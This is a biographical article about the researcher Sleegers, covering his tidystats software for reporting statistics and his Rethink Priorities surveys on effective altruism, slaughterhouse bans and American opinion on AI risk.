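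The replication article contains a small error of another kind. When comparing how conflicted the two choice groups felt, it reports an effect of 0.038 with an interval from 0.11 to 0.036, but an interval's lower limit can't be higher than its upper limit. The accompanying test statistic is negative, so two minus signs are evidently missing. The error doesn't affect any conclusion, but it is an example of the mistakes that can occur between analysis and publication.

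Sleegers wrote tidystats to prevent such errors. In its introduction, tidystats (2022) identifies two problems, incorrect and incomplete reporting. It attributes incorrect reporting to researchers copying results by hand from their statistics program into a text editor. Reporting is incomplete because an article that included every number would be hard to read.

The software has two parts, an R package and an add-in for Microsoft Word. Suppose a researcher wants to report a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. R includes a small data set that records how much extra sleep ten people got on each of two drugs. Because the same people took both drugs, the right choice is a paired test, which compares each person with themselves. The researcher runs it, stores the output under the name `sleep_test`, and adds three lines, much like those in the example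 on RDocumentation:

```
results <- list()
results <- add_stats(results, sleep_test, type = "primary")
write_stats(results, "results.json")
```

The first line creates an empty list. The second extracts the numbers from the test, such as the t value, degrees of freedom and p-value, and adds them to the list under the identifier `sleep_test`, unless the researcher chooses another. The researcher can also label the analysis as primary, secondary or exploratory, record whether it was preregistered, and add notes. The third line saves everything in a file that other people and programs can read.

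In Word, the researcher opens the add-in and uploads the file. According to the tidystats add-in guide, the add-in then lists the analyses, and clicking the plus sign next to one inserts its statistics in American Psychological Association style. Here, these would include t(9) = −4.06, p = .003. The researcher can use checkboxes to leave out some of the numbers.

If the researcher later corrects a mistake in the data, they rerun the R script, upload the new file and click "Update statistics". The add-in replaces every number that has the same identifier. It can't match a result whose identifier has changed, and it doesn't rewrite the sentence around a number. If the new p-value is .08, for example, the word "significant" will stay in the text until someone edits it.

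Tidystats prevents typing errors, lost minus signs and outdated numbers, as long as the researcher inserts every result through the add-in. It doesn't check whether the analysis was right. If the researcher had treated the two sets of sleep data as coming from different people, the result would have been p = .079 instead of .003, and tidystats would have inserted it just as accurately.

The software also cannot stop selective reporting, because researchers decide which analyses to add and whether to call them preregistered. But it makes complete reporting easier, since the shared file can hold results that would clutter the article, and readers can look them up there.

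The software can also introduce errors. According to the tidystats version history, early versions assumed that the confidence intervals of some tests were always 95% intervals, and mislabelled some analyses of variance. Sleegers fixed both bugs. Researchers still have to extract the statistics themselves for analyses that the package doesn't support, which brings back some of the risk of copying errors.

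*Save Output of Statistical Tests* (Sleegers, 2026) documented version 0.7.0 of tidystats in May. The current version, 0.7.1, mainly repairs automated tests that failed when other packages changed. Evidence of use is modest. RDocumentation showed 473 downloads a month for the older version 0.5, but one person may download a package several times and never use it in a paper. Another developer's account hosts a tidystats add-in for Google Docs, which suggests that at least one other person found the idea worth building on.

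## Survey research at Rethink Priorities and public opinion on AI

At Rethink Priorities, Sleegers measured people's attitudes and tested what changes them. He worked in a small team whose reports usually end with a list of each person's contributions. He co-wrote several reports on the effective altruism movement and helped run and analyse a survey about slaughterhouses. His only known credit on AI research is for the graphs in a 2023 study of why some Americans reject a warning about extinction from AI.

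### The survey team

David Moss, the principal research director, oversees the surveys. He studied philosophy at Cambridge and does academic research in moral psychology, according to Rethink Priorities' *David Moss*. Jamie Elsey, the clinical psychologist who joined at about the same time as Sleegers, wrote his doctoral thesis on new treatments for anxiety disorders. He is the team's main author on AI, and his staff page, Rethink Priorities' *Jamie Elsey*, lists five reports on attitudes to AI or on how people use language models, the software behind chatbots.

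Sleegers appears more often on surveys of the effective altruism movement. In *Announcing EA Survey 2022*, Moss and Sleegers (2022) invited members to take a version they had shortened to about ten minutes. Sleegers also answered readers' questions about the results. When one asked which podcasts bring people into the movement, he coded the written answers by podcast and found that Sam Harris's show accounted for 62.6% of the mentions.

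In the comments on *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024), another reader complained that "mental health" in one question could mean either a cause worth funding or care for the movement's own members. Sleegers replied that the team had added "not as part of EA movement building" to the question. The survey was already open, so earlier answers remain ambiguous.

Because most of the team's work was for private clients, Sleegers may also have worked on AI projects that never became public.

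### What weighting can and cannot repair

The team recruited people for its surveys of the American public through Prolific, a website whose members answer questionnaires for money. Members choose to join, so they are not a probability sample. Some groups are more common among them than in the population, and weighting corrects for this.

Suppose a sample is 70% young and 30% old, while the population is 40% young and 60% old. In the sample, 40% of the young people and 60% of the old people support a policy.

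raw support = 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 46%

weighted support = 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 60% = 52%

Each young respondent counts as 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, of a person, and each old respondent as 0.6/0.3, or 2 people. This correction makes the result less precise, because it now depends heavily on a minority of respondents. With 1,000 respondents, the effective sample size is only 700 by a standard formula (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights).

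Weighting also assumes that the old people in the sample think like old people in general. Suppose old people who take online surveys support the policy more than other old people do, and true support among the old is only 50%. Support in the population is then 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 50% = 46%. The raw figure happened to be correct, and weighting moved the estimate six points away from it.

Real surveys have to balance many traits at once. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) adjusted the answers of 2,444 adults for age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. A sample of that size has few or no people for most combinations of these traits, so they used multilevel regression and poststratification. They fitted a model that predicts a person's answer from their traits, using the answers of people with similar traits. They then predicted opinion for every combination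 and averaged the predictions, weighting each by its combination's share of the population.

About 7% of American adults never used the internet in 2021, and an online sample cannot include them. Elsey and Moss reasonably considered this a minor problem, because if these adults' answers differed from everyone else's by 30 points, the overall result would move by only about 2 points. But far fewer people join sites that pay them to take surveys than use the internet, and weighting cannot show whether those who join think differently from others of the same age, education and party.

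### A ban on slaughterhouses

In 2017 the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to animals, reported that about 43% of Americans in its survey agreed with the statement "I support a ban on slaughterhouses". Yet 97% agreed that eating meat is a personal choice, and only about 1% of Americans are vegetarian. Some animal advocates took the surprisingly wide support for a ban as a reason to make bolder demands.

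Rethink Priorities tested the finding in 2022. Sleegers and Elsey ran the surveys, analysed the answers and drew the graphs, and a colleague wrote the report. The team told 700 Americans that some members of Congress were proposing to make slaughterhouses illegal, and explained what happens in them. Respondents read one argument for the ban, that killing animals is wrong, and one against it, that people have a right to eat meat if they choose. They could then support the ban, oppose it or say they didn't know. Half of them also had to explain their answer.

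Weighted support was 20.4% among people who did not have to explain their answer and 7.9% among those who did. The intervals overlap (11.0% to 34.7%, and 4.3% to 14.0%), but a rough calculation from them gives p ≈ .03 for the difference, so asking for reasons probably lowered support. Much of the uncertainty seems to come from the weighting. Each group had 350 people, but the first interval is about as wide as one from a simple random sample of 45.

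In a second survey, the team asked all 2,698 respondents for their reasons. Of these, 15.7% supported the ban and 67.7% opposed it. Support was twice as high as in the first survey with the same wording, although chance could explain some of the increase. The team suspected that the rest of the questionnaire, which was about rodent poison, may have made people more sympathetic to animals. A script for cleaning the rodent poison data loads Sleegers's tidystats software, so at least one colleague had it installed.

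The fall from 43% to 20% or less is harder to attribute to any one cause, because the question, the answer options and the samples all differed. Misunderstanding probably explains part of it. When two other researchers repeated the 2017 survey, more than a quarter of the ban's supporters said they had not known that they would be unable to eat meat without slaughterhouses.

A researcher at the Sentience Institute objected that no wording is neutral and that the new wording was itself biased against the ban, because it reminded people of their right to eat meat. The objection is fair, but voters in a real referendum would hear the same argument many times. The lower figures are therefore probably a better guide to such a vote, and the higher figure may mostly reflect unease about how farms treat animals.

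### The effective altruism movement after FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the effective altruism movement's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022. The movement's annual survey was already under way, so the team worked with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's groups and events, to add questions in December. Moss and Sleegers reported the answers of 1,312 people in Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*.

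| The crisis gave me concerns about ... | Agreed |
|---|---|
| the movement's central organisations | 58% |
| its community and norms | 55% |
| the leaders of those organisations | 48% |
| its principles or philosophy | 25% |

Another 31% had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures, and 38% were less likely to associate themselves with it in public. Respondents also rated their satisfaction with the community 0.54 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than they recalled it being before the crisis.

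Memory is a weak basis for such a comparison. In *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024) asked people in late 2023 how satisfied they had been just after the collapse. Respondents' answers averaged 6.9, but the score recorded in 2022 was 7.4. This 0.5-point error is as large as the drop the first survey had measured.

The team had a second measure that did not depend on memory. Because people took the annual survey on different days, Moss and Sleegers could fit a curve to satisfaction by date, and the curve fell after the news broke. A reader pointed out that it seemed to start falling before then. Sleegers answered that the later scores were pulling the smoothed line down, and that the data from before 9 November showed no decline on their own. He was "more worried about possible confounds", because committed members tend to answer early and the crisis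 might have driven unhappy people to take the survey. Satisfaction fell at every level of commitment, so the tendency of committed members to answer early is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

Sleegers also checked whether people had avoided the topic. Of those who saw the FTX questions, 80.1% agreed to answer them, compared with 83.1% for a set of optional questions before the crisis. The small difference suggests that people who opened the survey were not especially reluctant to discuss FTX, but it doesn't account for anyone who had already left the movement in disgust. The same limitation applies to the finding in *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) that 84.1% expected still to be involved in three years.

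### American opinion on AI

Members of the effective altruism movement worry about AI far more than the American public did in 2023. In *EA Survey 2024*, they ranked AI risks and global health as the highest priorities. Elsey and Moss polled American adults in April 2023 and found that only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war. In their daily lives, 72% worried little or not at all about AI's effects.

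Elsey and Moss wrote the report on that poll, a third colleague helped develop the questions, and Elsey did the analysis and graphs. Sleegers is not credited. Elsey and Moss also produced the team's June 2023 poll on extinction risk and its larger 2025 survey of about 5,600 adults, *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*.

The April 2023 poll is useful here because it repeated questions from other pollsters, sometimes with deliberate changes:

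| Question | Earlier poll | Elsey and Moss |
|---|---|---|
| Pause some AI research | YouGov: 58–61% support | 51% support |
| Regulate AI through an agency like the one for drugs | Monmouth: 55% for, 41% against | 70% for, 21% against |
| Will AI do more good or more harm? | Monmouth: 9% good, 41% harm | 48% good, 31% harm |
| Will AI cause human extinction? | YouGov, no time limit: 44% at least somewhat likely | At least moderately likely: 9% within 10 years, 22% within 50 |

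Elsey and Moss suggested that support for a pause was lower in their poll because they had also told people that some technology leaders opposed it. This is doubtful, because one of YouGov's three versions also included a statement of opposition, and 60% still supported the pause. The two polls also differed by 15 points on the regulation question, even though the wording was nearly the same. Differences in samples, methods or dates can evidently change a result by that much.

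Wording is a better explanation for the large gap between the polls on good and harm. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may bring hostile robots to mind. It also offered fewer options, so people who leaned slightly one way may have settled for "equal", which 46% chose, compared with 19% in the later poll. But the options can't fully explain the gap, because finer options should also have drawn some of those people towards "more harm", and that answer was 10 points less common in the later poll.

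The clearest case is extinction from AI. Elsey and Moss asked the same people about two periods, and 9% saw a serious chance of it within 10 years, compared with 22% within 50 years. A headline figure for this belief means little without the period it covers.

These numbers are now out of date. By April 2025, *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) described people in the United States and Britain as more concerned than optimistic about AI.

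### Why some people rejected the extinction warning

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the team's June poll, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

To find out why people disagreed, the team showed the statement to 1,101 new respondents and asked them to briefly describe their reasons. The Effective Altruism Forum attributes the resulting report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (2023), to Moss and Sleegers. According to the credits, Moss wrote the text and checked Lance Bush's coding of the answers, and Sleegers produced the plots.

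Of the 342 people who disagreed, 36% said that other problems, often climate change, mattered more, 23.4% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought it was not a threat yet. Fewer argued that humans would stay in control (8.8%), pointed to AI's benefits (8.8%), or thought AI incapable of harm (5.0%), often on the grounds that it lacks feelings. One answer could count towards several themes.

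The statement's wording may partly explain the most common objection. To agree, people had to accept both that AI is dangerous and that it ranks with pandemics and nuclear war, and many respondents rejected only the ranking. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Such a person could still favour strict regulation, so the 26% who disagreed in June did not all oppose action on AI.

The percentages also count only what people thought to mention. Many more than 8.8% might have agreed, if asked, that humans will stay in control of AI. Moss and Sleegers caution that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions, a problem Nisbett and Wilson raised in the 1970s. The team did not weight this sample, so the figures describe the respondents better than the country as a whole.

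Younger people named other priorities more often than older people did (43.3% against 27.8%, p = .0027). The team looked for differences across several themes and demographic groups, so some would be expected to appear by chance. If it made 24 comparisons, for example, the probability of at least one p-value this small would be about 6%. Moss and Sleegers call the analysis exploratory and ask for a larger study to confirm it. They also recommend experiments to test whether messages that mention extinction, or compare AI with other threats, are more persuasive than messages that don't.

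Sleegers has made no known public statement of his own views on AI. His Bluesky posts between October 2023 and November 2025 deal with psychology, statistics and animals, and his known comments on the Effective Altruism Forum explain survey data. The surveys record respondents' views rather than his, and making the graphs for a study doesn't imply agreement with its recommendations.
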